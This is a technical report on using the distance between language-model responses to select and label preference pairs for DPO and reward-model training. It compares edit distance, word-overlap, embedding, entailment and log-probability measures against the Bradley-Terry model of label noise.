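# Using the distance between model responses to build preference data

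## What a preference pair is and what distance can tell about it

Preference data are comparisons that developers use to teach a language model which answers people want. Each comparison, called a preference pair, consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labeled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). A model can easily generate many responses, but labeling them takes more work because somebody has to read both answers and judge them. Several methods therefore use the distance between the two texts, which a computer can calculate with very little work. A distance measure is a number for how different two texts are in wording or meaning, and a similarity measure is a number for how alike they are. How much of the judging such a number can replace depends on what a label records and how labels can be wrong.

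### From a prompt to a label

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the standard procedure in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Developers start with a model that has already learned to follow instructions from example answers. They give it a prompt, sample two responses, and ask a person which one is better. Sampling involves chance, so the same prompt can yield different answers. Responses are on-policy when they come from the model that the developers intend to train, but they can also come from other models. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes that pairs typically come either from one model under different sampling settings or from two different models. Many pipelines sample more than two responses per prompt. Five responses make 10 possible pairs and sixteen make 120, so developers have to decide which pairs are worth labeling.

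The label can come from a judge model instead of a person. A judge model is a language model asked to say which of two responses is better. *AIR* (2025) gives prompts that have the judge model score a single response from 0 to 9, and prompts that have it read both responses and score each. A reward model is trained to score responses as human raters would, and the difference between its scores for the two responses is the reward margin.

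Labelling takes even less effort with a rule that always prefers the response from the stronger of two models. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) built one dataset with this rule and another by labelling the same pairs with a reward model. The reward model chose the stronger model's response in about 70% of pairs.

Raters are asked to compare answers instead of marking each one because they use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which studied paintings, not text, one annotator's average mark was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme marks ranged from 10% to 81%. Rankings from pairwise choices matched the group consensus more closely than ratings did (correlations of 0.777 to 0.923, against 0.714 to 0.870). A comparison removes the effect of a rater's habit of marking high or low, and there is no obvious reason why that should be true only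 for paintings.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Two careful people can still disagree about the same pair. The usual way to model this is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each response a quality r and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference alone:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The difference r(a) − r(b) is the quality gap. Nobody observes it directly, but a reward margin is an estimate of it. The table gives the probability p that a label marks the better response as preferred, for several gaps. Its last column gives the probability that two independent labels agree, which is p² + (1 − p)².

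| Quality gap | Label names the better response | Two independent labels agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

At a gap of 0.2, 45% of labels are label errors, meaning that they name the worse response as the better one. At a gap of 3, 5% are. This difference is the main reason it matters which pairs go to the raters.

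Quality scores can be compared only between responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the quality of every response to a prompt leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. If an answer to one prompt scores 4 and an answer to another scores 3, we therefore can't tell from the scores which answer is better.

The model also assumes that a single number per response is enough. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, point out that a single number cannot represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same objection to any scalar reward. When preferences form a cycle, "the quality gap" has no fixed meaning. For most pairs the gap is a workable approximation, and nearly every method for building preference data relies on it.

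### What training does with a pair

Developers can use the pairs to fit a reward model. They adjust its parameters to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which pushes the two scores apart in the direction of the label, and then train the language model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. For a pair with a chosen and b rejected, its loss is

L = −log σ( β log[π(a)/π₀(a)] − β log[π(b)/π₀(b)] ).

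Here π(a) is the probability that the model being trained gives to response a, given the prompt, and π₀(a) is the probability under a frozen reference copy, usually the model before this training. The constant β sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to the reference.

The formula is derived from the model that would earn the most reward while staying close to the reference. That model has probabilities proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β). Solving for r gives β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's, and the remaining difference replaces r(a) − r(b) in the Bradley-Terry formula.

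DPO raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. Before training, both ratios equal 1, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3, then with β = 0.1 the bracket becomes 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47.

The standard loss has two properties that matter when selecting pairs. First, its gradient has a larger weight the more the model currently disagrees with the label. If the model already favours the truly better response by 2 on its implicit reward scale, a correct label gets a weight of 0.12 and a wrong label gets 0.88, about seven times as much. Second, the loss doesn't account for how much better the chosen response is. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists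 this as a key limitation, because the loss treats marginal and overwhelming preferences the same way.

The other consequence is that the model learns from any difference between the two responses. If both open with the same sentence, its probability appears in both halves of the loss and cancels. Everything after the texts diverge still counts, and the loss does not distinguish a corrected fact from a change of tone. Huang and Goyal divide the differences in a pair into desired ones, such as greater helpfulness, and noisy ones, such as a different writing style in the answer to a factual question. A superficial difference is one in length, format, tone or wording that does not affect how well the response does its task.

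### Where distance comes in

Distance can enter before the label, in the label, or after it, and these uses ask very different things of it.

It can help to choose which pairs of responses to label. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) describes a typical training loop in which the model writes several candidate responses to a prompt, a selection rule picks some pairs of them, a judge model labels those pairs, and a DPO update follows. The paper compares random selection with a rule based on the model's uncertainty, but a selection rule could also use distance. *REAL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) selects pairs this way. It represents each response by an embedding, a vector that a model computes from the text, and compares embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. The method can pick the least similar pair among the candidates, and a person then judges which response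 is better.

A more ambitious use of distance is to decide which response is better, in place of a rater. Errors in the distance measure then become errors in the preference labels. The *REAL* paper mentions an earlier method, SLiC, that selects responses close to a gold answer from a human annotator. The paper argues that gold answers take extra work to obtain and may keep the model from learning to write anything better.

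Some methods use similarity and need no raters but fall outside the scope of this report. *ZEBRA* (2025), for example, uses the similarity of two models' benchmark scores to decide whose responses to pair, but the scores themselves determine which response is chosen.

After scoring, distance can help to filter or rank the pairs. Huang and Goyal divide a normalised reward margin by the distance between the two responses and keep the pairs with the highest result. The reward model has already determined which response is better, so distance serves as an estimate of how much else differs, and a large distance counts against the pair. In *REAL*, a large distance counts in the pair's favour. The two methods do not contradict each other outright, because Huang and Goyal's method uses a reward margin, while *REAL* has no information about quality. Whether distance is good or bad for preference data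 therefore depends on the stage at which it is used.

### Why two responses and a distance cannot make a label

The distance between responses a and b is the same in either order, but a preference must reverse when the responses are swapped, so distance alone can't determine which response to label as better. Zhang and colleagues state this requirement in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* for a preference score s that is positive when the first response is better: s(a over b) = −s(b over a), so a response scored against itself gets 0.

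Suppose we compute the score from the distance alone, as s(a over b) = f(d(a, b)) for some function f. Swapping the responses leaves d unchanged, so the score stays the same. But the score must also change sign, and only 0 equals its own negative. Every such rule therefore makes every pair a tie, however good the distance measure is.

For the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?", the responses "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney" differ by one substituted word. That distance of 1 is the same in either order, so it doesn't show which response is better.

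Adding a reference answer z breaks the symmetry. The pair can be scored by s(a over b) = d(b, z) − d(a, z), which favors the response nearer to z and changes sign when the responses are swapped. If the reference is "The capital is Canberra", the correct response is at distance 0 and the Sydney response is at distance 1, so the correct response is preferred. If the reference mistakenly named Sydney, the same formula would favor the Sydney response by the same margin.

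Other samples from the model can serve as z, for example by preferring the response with the smaller average distance to the rest. This requires at least three samples, because with only two, both averages equal the distance between the pair, and the responses tie. It also requires a model that is right more often than wrong on the prompt. If the model usually answers Sydney, its Sydney responses will tend to have the smaller average distance and be preferred over its correct ones.

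Some similarity measures are not symmetric, but the asymmetry does not necessarily show which response is better. One such measure is the share of one text's words that also occur in the other. If a long response contains every word of a short one, the share is 100% for the short response and perhaps 30% for the long one. This difference mainly reflects which text is longer.

Distance might still indicate the size of the quality gap, though not which response is better. Identical responses have no quality gap, but otherwise distance and quality are only loosely related. If the question is what Australia's capital is, "Canberra" and "Sydney" differ by one word, but only Canberra is correct. Two sound explanations of photosynthesis can share few phrases and be equally good. People can judge likeness without judging quality. The raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional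 Lens* (2026) were told to rate only how alike two responses were, not which was better. They first gave an overall rating, and in a later round rated meaning and form separately. A distance measure that mixes meaning with form will give a large distance even when only the layout changes.

### Reliable labels and valid labels

*REAL* is based on the hope that dissimilar responses tend to differ more in quality, so that raters make fewer errors when labeling them. Testing this requires distinguishing a label's reliability (whether raters would give it again) from its validity (whether it reflects quality).

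Reliability is easier to measure, and it is modest. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for the 46 pairs where they had first called that response much better, and 58.6% for the 29 where they had called it slightly better. Slight preferences are common in most datasets and not far from noise, though both groups here are small.

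Different people agree at a similar rate. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if every pair had the same quality gap, 71.4% agreement would imply a gap of about 1.6 and errors in about 17% of single labels. If the gaps vary, the error rate is higher. Agreement also varied by subject and was higher on law than on the arts. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports that five annotators were unanimous on only about a quarter of their items, and that a judge model matched the human verdict best where the humans agreed.

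Judge models seem much more consistent than human annotators. On 300 sampled prompts in *TaP* (2025), language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, while human annotators did so nearly 80% of the time. Higher agreement doesn't mean the labels are better. A reward model that returns the same score every time can still be wrong, and *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) shows a pair in which such a model had marked the correct answer as the rejected one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a judge model matched 59.6% of users' clear preferences and a group of reward models matched 58.8% on average. Both favoured responses that drew on the user's stored personal details far more often than the users did.

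A shared bias can even raise agreement between labels. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad et al., 2025) models the observed labels as a mixture in which a fraction ε follows some bias, such as a taste for length, and the rest follows the true preference. Suppose the shorter of two responses is better by a quality gap of 1, and a judge picks the longer one regardless of quality 80% of the time. The longer, worse response then wins 0.2 × 27% + 80%, or about 85% of the labels. Two such labels agree 75% of the time, compared with 61% for unbiased raters, and collecting more of them only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

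Written instructions are one defence. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) required annotators to put correctness first and to consider length, fluency and formatting only when responses were otherwise tied. Annotators could also declare a tie or reject both responses.

This problem is worse for distance, because two responses can be far apart due to their length or style. Raters who share a taste for one style will label such a pair consistently. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel a sample of existing pairs, and it reproduced the recorded labels more often when the responses were dissimilar. This is evidence of reliability, but it would be evidence of validity only if GPT-4 and the original raters did not favor the same superficial differences.

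## How to measure the distance between two text responses

Every distance measure compares some features of two texts and leaves out the rest. The simplest measures count words or characters, and the more expensive ones run a model over the text. The same two responses can therefore be close on one measure and far apart on another. Three short answers make this easy to check:

- A: "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level."
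- B: "Water boils at 90 °C at sea level."
- C: "At sea level, water reaches its boiling point at 100 °C."

Responses A and C are correct and mean the same thing, while B gives the wrong temperature. If a distance tracked the quality gap, it would be small between A and C and large between A and B.

### Edit distance

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The unit can be a character or a token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A program finds the distance by filling in a table. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i tokens of one text and the first j tokens of the other. Then

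D(i, j) = min( D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c ),

where c is 0 if the two tokens at positions i and j are the same and 1 if they differ. The three options correspond to deleting a token, inserting one, and keeping or substituting one. Texts of m and n tokens need about m × n steps, so two responses of 500 tokens need 250,000, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

If we count whole words and ignore case and punctuation, turning A into B takes one substitution and turning A into C takes 9 edits. The shortest sequence of edits from A to C inserts "at sea level" at the front, keeps "water" and one "at", and replaces the other six words. Edit distance has no operation for moving a phrase, so a reordered sentence is almost as far from the original as a new one.

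The measure reflects differences in length, vocabulary and word order, and weights every edit equally. Changing 100 to 99 counts as one edit, as does changing 100 to 900. The wrong answer is therefore nine times closer to A than the correct paraphrase is.

### Shared words and phrases

Jaccard similarity compares the sets of distinct words in the two texts:

J(a, b) = (number of words in both) / (number of words in either).

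A and B share 6 of their 8 distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.75. A and C share 6 of 11, so theirs is 0.55. Computing it takes only one pass over each text. Jaccard similarity ignores word order, so "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have a similarity of 1. It is also sensitive to length. If a short answer has 50 distinct words and a longer one contains all of them among its 200, their similarity is 0.25 even if they agree on every point.

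ROUGE and BLEU count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens, and this brings some word order back in. Researchers use both to compare a model's output with a reference text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formulas for ROUGE. ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the output. ROUGE-L is the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the reference. BLEU works from the other side, with the share pₙ of the output's n-grams that occur in the reference:

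BLEU = min(1, e^(1 − r/c)) · (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4),

where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the output. The first factor penalises outputs that are shorter than the reference. Neither measure is symmetric, so someone comparing two responses has to average the two directions or combine precision and recall. The table treats A as the reference.

| Measure | A and B (wrong number) | A and C (correct paraphrase) |
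|---|---|---|
| Edit distance in words | 1 | 9 |
| Edit distance divided by the longer length | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| BLEU | 0.50 | 0.00 |

ROUGE-1 scores B and C equally because each contains seven of A's eight words. All the other measures put the wrong answer (B) closer to A than the paraphrase (C). BLEU gives C a score of 0 because A and C share no run of four words, and one zero factor makes the product zero. Smoothed versions of BLEU replace the zero factor with a small positive number.

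Real pairs cause similar trouble to this artificial example. *Reverse Engineering User Stories from Code using Large Language Models* (2025) tested BLEU and ROUGE on short descriptions of software features. Paraphrases with about half their words changed averaged 65 on BLEU, and pairs with different meanings averaged 56. The ROUGE averages were 55 and 50. With only 20 pairs in each group, we can conclude little from such narrow gaps except that the two groups' scores overlap.

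### Cosine similarity of embeddings

Embeddings are supposed to fix the problem with paraphrases. There are two common ways to get one. The first uses the language model itself, which computes a vector called a hidden state for every token. In *REAL*, Zhang and colleagues average the hidden states of the last layer over the L tokens of a response and compare the averages:

e(a) = (1/L) · Σ hₗ, cos(a, b) = e(a)·e(b) / (‖e(a)‖ ‖e(b)‖).

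Researchers also compute the centered hidden embedding similarity score from hidden states and use it to flag pairs that are too similar to train on. The second way uses a sentence encoder, a separate and usually smaller model trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.

Both methods need one model pass per response, and the arithmetic on the resulting vectors takes little compute. For sixteen responses to a prompt, 16 passes are enough to compare all 120 pairs.

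Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested both kinds of embedding on short factual answers, using 1,000 pairs per test. When they changed only the key fact in correct answers, a sentence encoder gave the original and altered versions an average cosine of 0.91. Hidden states gave 0.87 for contradictory answers with the same ending, such as "Paris is the capital" and "Madrid is the capital". The paper's explanation is that sentence encoders mainly capture the topic, while hidden states serve to predict the next token and so depend heavily on the most recent words.

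Showing that a measure fails requires comparing its scores for pairs that differ in meaning with its scores for paraphrases. A high average for the first kind is not enough, because two correct paraphrases might also score 0.97. *Do LLMs Understand Context?* (Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues, 2026) gives one such comparison. One of its sentence pairs differs only in harmless word order, and the other swaps who won and who lost. BLEU, three forms of ROUGE, BERTScore and two sentence encoders each gave the two pairs nearly the same high score. This is only one example, but it shows that embeddings, like word counts, can miss a change in meaning.

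### BERTScore

A single vector for a whole response averages away detail. BERTScore keeps one vector per token and matches tokens between the texts. Its recall is

R = (1/|a|) · Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ),

so each token of a is paired with the most similar token of b. Precision does the same starting from b, and the usual score is F = 2PR/(P + R). The cost is one encoder pass per text plus m × n cosines between tokens. An optional weighting gives rare words more influence, so that "100" would count for more than "at".

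Because the vectors depend on context, a synonym can match well without sharing any letters. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) describes BERTScore as more robust to paraphrase than BLEU or ROUGE, and notes that it depends on the encoder.

The matching step can miss errors, since a wrong word used in the right place can still closely match a word in the other text. *MedMeta* (2026) had models write the conclusions of medical reviews, once from the true evidence and once from evidence with its findings negated, and compared them with the published conclusions. Gemini Flash 2.5's conclusions had a BERTScore of 0.855 with true evidence and 0.845 with negated evidence, while o4-mini's had 0.835 and 0.840. These differences are within the standard errors, so BERTScore could barely distinguish right conclusions from wrong ones on this task.

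Simple measures can score similarity better than more elaborate ones. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) compared seven ways of scoring the similarity of two instructions, and a word-level combination of BLEU and ROUGE-L beat the embedding measures. When the two instructions were related but asked for different things, the word-level score dropped, while BERTScore could stay high.

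### Negation, numbers and factual errors

Negation is the best-known weakness of embeddings. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives an example with a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a negated version. Most of the general-purpose embedding models tested on it failed to place the paraphrase clearly closer to the original sentence than the negated version.

Text distance can mislead partly because negating a sentence usually changes only a word or two, while rewording it changes nearly all of them. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured this on a small set of instructions. Reversed instructions had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, compared with about 0.06 for faithful rewrites. The reversal also moved the embedding less than the rewrite did in all 180 comparisons, which covered 20 sentences and nine encoder configurations.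 One instruction to withhold a study drug had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with an instruction to administer it.

Frias then built pairs in which reversals and paraphrases had the same word overlap, and most of the effect disappeared. Reversals moved the embedding more than paraphrases did in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two best encoders separated reversals from close paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen reversal is farther from the original than a randomly chosen paraphrase is, so 0.5 is chance. The better embeddings therefore contain information about negation, but differences in wording outweigh it. The study has only 80 matched pairs and one annotator, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the mechanism is plausible and applies directly to preference data, because sampled responses vary a great deal in wording and that variation will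 dominate a ranking by cosine.

In the same study, an encoder from a deployed system was worse at detecting some smaller changes than at detecting negation. On a held-out set, its AUROC was 0.44 for negations, 0.13 for changes from "must" to "should", and 0.07 for changes of quantity or unit. The last two values are so far below 0.5 that the altered texts must nearly always have been closer to the original than the faithful rewrites were.

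*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the right answer gives a 20% stake and the wrong one a 5% stake. A model passes if its embedding of the right answer has the higher cosine similarity with the question. The models averaged 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Those built from large language models averaged 56%, and BERT-style encoders 51%. Accuracy also depended on the number's format. It was 62% for numbers such as 0.8 and at chance for four-digit integers. This test is harder than detecting that two answers contain different numbers, because the embedding has to reflect which number satisfies the condition. The two answers may still get somewhat different vectors, but nothing in the results suggests that the size of that difference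 would track how serious the error is.

Embedding distance can catch factual errors that take a response off topic, but it is a poor guide to errors that stay on topic. In *The Semantic Illusion* (2025), embedding scores completely separated faithful from hallucinated answers on an easier dataset. The two groups overlapped heavily on a set of real model hallucinations, because those answers kept the topic and style of correct ones. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) compared models' descriptions of people with reference descriptions. The average cosine similarity was 0.88 when a judge found that the model recognised the person and 0.80 when the model had produced something else. No cutoff could separate the two groups, because an invented biography of a computer scientist still resembles a real computer scientist's biography.

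Further training of the encoder helps. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tunes encoders on synthetic examples of negation and hedging. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to place two correct answers to a question close together and an incorrect answer farther away. Using it in existing methods for estimating a model's uncertainty improved results in 120 of 126 test settings. Its training data required a judge model and reference answers to identify the correct responses. Their method also assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, which is reasonable for a question about the capital of France but not for a request for a poem or advice.

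### Two-way entailment

Entailment asks a more precise question than similarity does. A text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Natural language inference (NLI) models estimate the probability of this, and *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) uses them to define equivalence between responses to a prompt x:

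a ↔ b if P(a entails b | x) > τ and P(b entails a | x) > τ,

with τ a chosen threshold. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) credits the use of this test on sampled responses to Kuhn and colleagues (2023), who grouped responses by meaning to estimate a model's uncertainty. The result is yes or no. Anyone who wants a graded distance can take 1 minus the smaller of the two probabilities.

A reliable NLI model should get the boiling-water example right, since A and C imply each other and A contradicts B. But this takes more compute than embeddings. Each pair of responses needs two passes, so sixteen responses need 240 passes instead of 16. More generally, *HEDGE* (2025) notes that the number of model passes grows with the square of the number of responses for entailment, but linearly for embeddings.

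Entailment-based measures can also give low similarity scores to correct answers that differ in length. Hoche and colleagues found that NLI models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 when comparing correct answers such as "It is Paris" with longer correct answers to the same question. Comparing a full sentence with the bare answer "Paris" gave 0.27.

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) reports a related problem with the question about Australia's capital. Several sampled answers correctly named Canberra but added invented details about its region or history. The short answers didn't entail those details, so the test counted the responses as different, and the estimated uncertainty rose to nearly its maximum. The paper treats this as a confound and extracts a short answer from each response before comparing them. That makes sense for testing whether the model can name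 the capital. For preference data, however, the test was arguably right to count the responses as different, because an answer with invented details is worse than one without them.

Entailment may not be worth the extra computation for grouping responses. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared entailment and embedding clusters with a human rater's groupings, and neither approach scored higher on every metric.

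### Difference in log-probability

Huang and Goyal use edit distance together with a measure that doesn't compare the words at all:

p(a, b) = | log π₀(a) − log π₀(b) |,

where π₀(a) is again the probability that the model gives to response a before training. It takes one pass per response, and for on-policy responses the program that sampled them can save the values for free.

The log-probability distance is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities a model assigns to two texts. A limerick and a tax table have a distance of 0 if the model assigns them the same probability. Length has a strong effect because each extra token lowers the log-probability. If tokens average a log-probability of −0.5, a 200-token response totals −100 and a 300-token response totals −150, so their distance is 50 because of length alone.

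The value also depends on which model does the scoring. Huang and Goyal report that the same pairs of responses from Gemma-2-9B differed in log-probability by 92 on average under LLaMA-2 and by 85 under the smaller LLaMA-3.2. Log-probability difference and edit distance can also rank datasets differently. Pairs sampled from LLaMA-2 were 427 token edits apart on average, compared with 370 for the Gemma pairs, but their average log-probability difference under LLaMA-2 was 32, compared with 92 for the Gemma pairs.

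### How length makes measures disagree

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured four preference datasets in two ways. Each dataset used the same 32,000 prompts, and the model to be trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one dataset, GPT-4 Turbo improved Llama's answers with as few changes as possible. Training on that dataset produced the strongest model.

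| How the pair was made | Jaccard similarity (%) | Edit distance (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and a light revision of it | 43.11 | 1108 |
| Two answers from Llama | 39.06 | 1258 |
| Two answers from other models | 18.05 | 1203 |
| An answer from Llama and one from a stronger model | 24.35 | 1607 |

Pairs from other models had less than half the Jaccard similarity of on-policy pairs, but their edit distance was about 4% smaller. Length is the likely reason. The edit distance between two texts can't exceed the length of the longer one, so it stays small for short responses even when they have little in common. Two unrelated ten-word answers are at most 10 edits apart, while two 400-word answers that differ in 40 words are 40 edits apart.

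The revised pairs come first on both measures, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that they have the best contrast "by a wide margin." But the revisions, which were meant to be minimal, still took 1,108 character edits on average, only 12% less than the distance between two separate samples from the same model.

Dividing edit distance by the length of the longer text keeps it between 0 and 1 and removes part of the length effect. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) shows that this doesn't always help. In its example, GPT-4o wrote three summaries of an encyclopedia article about hot dogs. Summaries A and B came from the same instruction to write a haiku, and summary C came from an instruction to write one short sentence.

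| Pair of summaries | Edit distance | Length-normalised | BERTScore (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (both haiku) | 17 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| A and C (haiku and sentence) | 16 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| B and C (haiku and sentence) | 17 | 0.81 | 0.10 |

Edit distance puts the first haiku (A) closer to the plain sentence (C) than to the other haiku (B), and normalising for length widens the gap. BERTScore puts the two haiku closest together. A judge model asked whether each summary followed the haiku instruction gave A and B the top score and C the bottom one. The raw edit distances differ by only one edit, so this example is weak evidence on its own.

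In a larger test, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also gave a writing model some or all of a simulated user's style preferences and compared its text with the user's own. A useful distance should shrink as the model receives more of the right preferences. In their main writing environment, the correlation was −0.12 for edit distance and −0.30 after normalising for length. A judge model that scored the text directly against the preferences reached 0.76. Normalising clearly helped here, but the correlation was still weak. Two texts written to the same instructions can differ in most of their words.

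Small decisions about tokens also change the result. If we count capitalized and lowercase forms as different words ("At" and "at", "Water" and "water"), the Jaccard similarity between the boiling-water answers A and C falls from 0.55 to 0.38.

### With or without the prompt

Zhang and colleagues embed each response without its prompt, which they found worked better for selecting pairs than including the prompt. They also found that these embeddings hardly change during DPO, so developers can choose the pairs once, before training starts.

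Averaging hidden states over both the prompt and the response can also make different responses look similar. Suppose a prompt has 300 tokens and each response has 100. In a model that processes text from left to right, the prompt's hidden states are identical in both texts, so three quarters of each average is the same. If the prompt's average and the two responses' own averages have equal magnitude and are at right angles to one another, the cosine between the combined embeddings is 0.9, so two responses with nothing in common would look almost identical. Longer prompts would raise the cosine further, and comparisons across prompts would partly reflect prompt length.

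A distance computed from the responses alone ignores the prompt, which determines which differences matter. A changed date is a serious error for a question about when something happened, but may be incidental for one about why it happened. Hoche and colleagues therefore feed the question to their encoder along with the answer. They train the encoder to push correct and incorrect answers to the same question apart, which counteracts the similarity added by the shared question text. An off-the-shelf encoder has not learned to do this. Adding the prompt to a model that wasn't trained with it can make the scores less accurate. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* found that putting each answer into a "Question: ... Answer: ..." template lowered the entailment scores even for nearly identical answers, and removing the template fixed the problem.

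### Which encoder, and how much of the text

The choice of encoder can matter more than whether the formula is cosine or something else. On Frias's matched pairs, the AUROC for telling whether two texts agreed ranged from 0.44 to 0.815 across encoder configurations. In the test by Deng and colleagues, one large model scored 74% on numbers such as 0.8, compared with 50% for RoBERTa, an older encoder.

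Cutoffs don't transfer well either. Frias found that the best cosine cutoff for separating agreement from disagreement shifted by a median of 0.26, depending on whether the texts had many words in common. A rule such as "discard pairs above 0.8" therefore has different effects with different encoders, and even with different prompts on the same encoder. Picking the least similar pair for each prompt avoids the need for a cutoff, but the ranking still depends on wording.

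Embedding distance can miss differences near the end of long responses. Many BERT-style encoders accept at most 512 tokens, and common software drops the rest without an error message. Two 900-token solutions that share their first 512 tokens but reach different answers at the end will then have a cosine similarity of exactly 1. Splitting each response into chunks and averaging their embeddings includes the ending but weakens its effect. An encoder with a longer input limit has the same problem if it averages over tokens, because one wrong number in 900 tokens directly changes only one of the 900 vectors. When the prompt has a short final answer, comparing the extracted answers separately is safer than relying on the distance between the full texts.

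## Choosing which pairs to label: how far apart is far enough

When a prompt has sixteen sampled responses and the budget covers one label, a developer must choose one of 120 possible pairs. One simple proposal is to label the two responses that differ most. Responses that are close together should have nearly the same quality, so a rater choosing between them is almost guessing. Responses that are far apart should differ more in quality, which makes the rater's choice more reliable, and reliable labels should make better training data. The claim about close responses follows from one assumption about how quality varies. The other claims need evidence, and researchers disagree about whether the most reliable labels are the most useful ones.

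### A limit on the quality gap

Suppose that quality changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then

|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ L · d(a, b),

where r is quality and d is the distance between the two responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label on a pair with quality gap g names the worse response with probability 1/(1 + e^g). A pair at distance d therefore has an error rate of at least

1 / (1 + e^(L·d)).

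With L = 2, two responses at a distance of 0.1 differ in quality by at most 0.2, so at least 45% of labels will favour the worse one. At a distance of 1, the gap can be as large as 2, which would bring the error rate down to 12%, but the gap can also be 0. The inequality only limits how large the gap can be, so it is a reason to avoid close pairs but doesn't show that distant pairs are better.

The case against close pairs also weakens when L is large, and for surface measures L is very large. If swapping "Canberra" for "Sydney" creates a gap of 3, L must be at least 3 per changed word. The correct boiling-water answer and its paraphrase are nine edits apart, so the inequality allows a gap of up to 27. Labels are 95% correct at a gap of only 3, so a limit of 27 doesn't show that the pair is hard to label.

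Embeddings have the same difficulty. Hoche and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.91 between correct answers and versions with the key fact changed. If changing the fact creates a gap of 3 over a cosine distance of 0.09, L is at least 33, and a pair with a cosine of 0.9 may have a gap of 3.3. A rater who knows the answer will label such a pair reliably, and some methods for scored pairs are designed to find close pairs with a large gap.

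L depends on the single worst pair, but a labelling rule only needs the reward gap to grow with distance on average. The design of reward models suggests how this could happen. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a language model turns the prompt and response into a hidden state h, and a final linear layer turns h into a score. The reward margin between responses a and b is then w·(h(a) − h(b)), where w is the linear layer's weight vector, so only the part of the difference that lies along w affects the margin.

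If the differences between hidden states pointed in random directions, the average margin would be about 0.8·‖w‖·d/√n in a space of n dimensions. Doubling the distance would double the average margin, but if one pair were twice as far apart as another, the closer pair would still have the larger margin about 30% of the time. Real differences are not random, because responses vary systematically in length and style, and that variation may or may not lie along w.

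Huang and colleagues also use cosine similarity to bound the change in reward, as part of a proof about their own training method. Two hidden states of length D are D·√(2(1 − cos)) apart, so the reward can change by at most L times that distance. The paper states this for vectors of length at most D, but the step needs equal lengths, because vectors of different lengths can point in the same direction and still be far apart. For vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.9 is a distance of 0.45 and a cosine of 0.99 is a distance of 0.14. The limit on the reward gap for pairs at 0.99, which look nearly identical by cosine, is therefore still about a third of the limit for pairs at 0.9.

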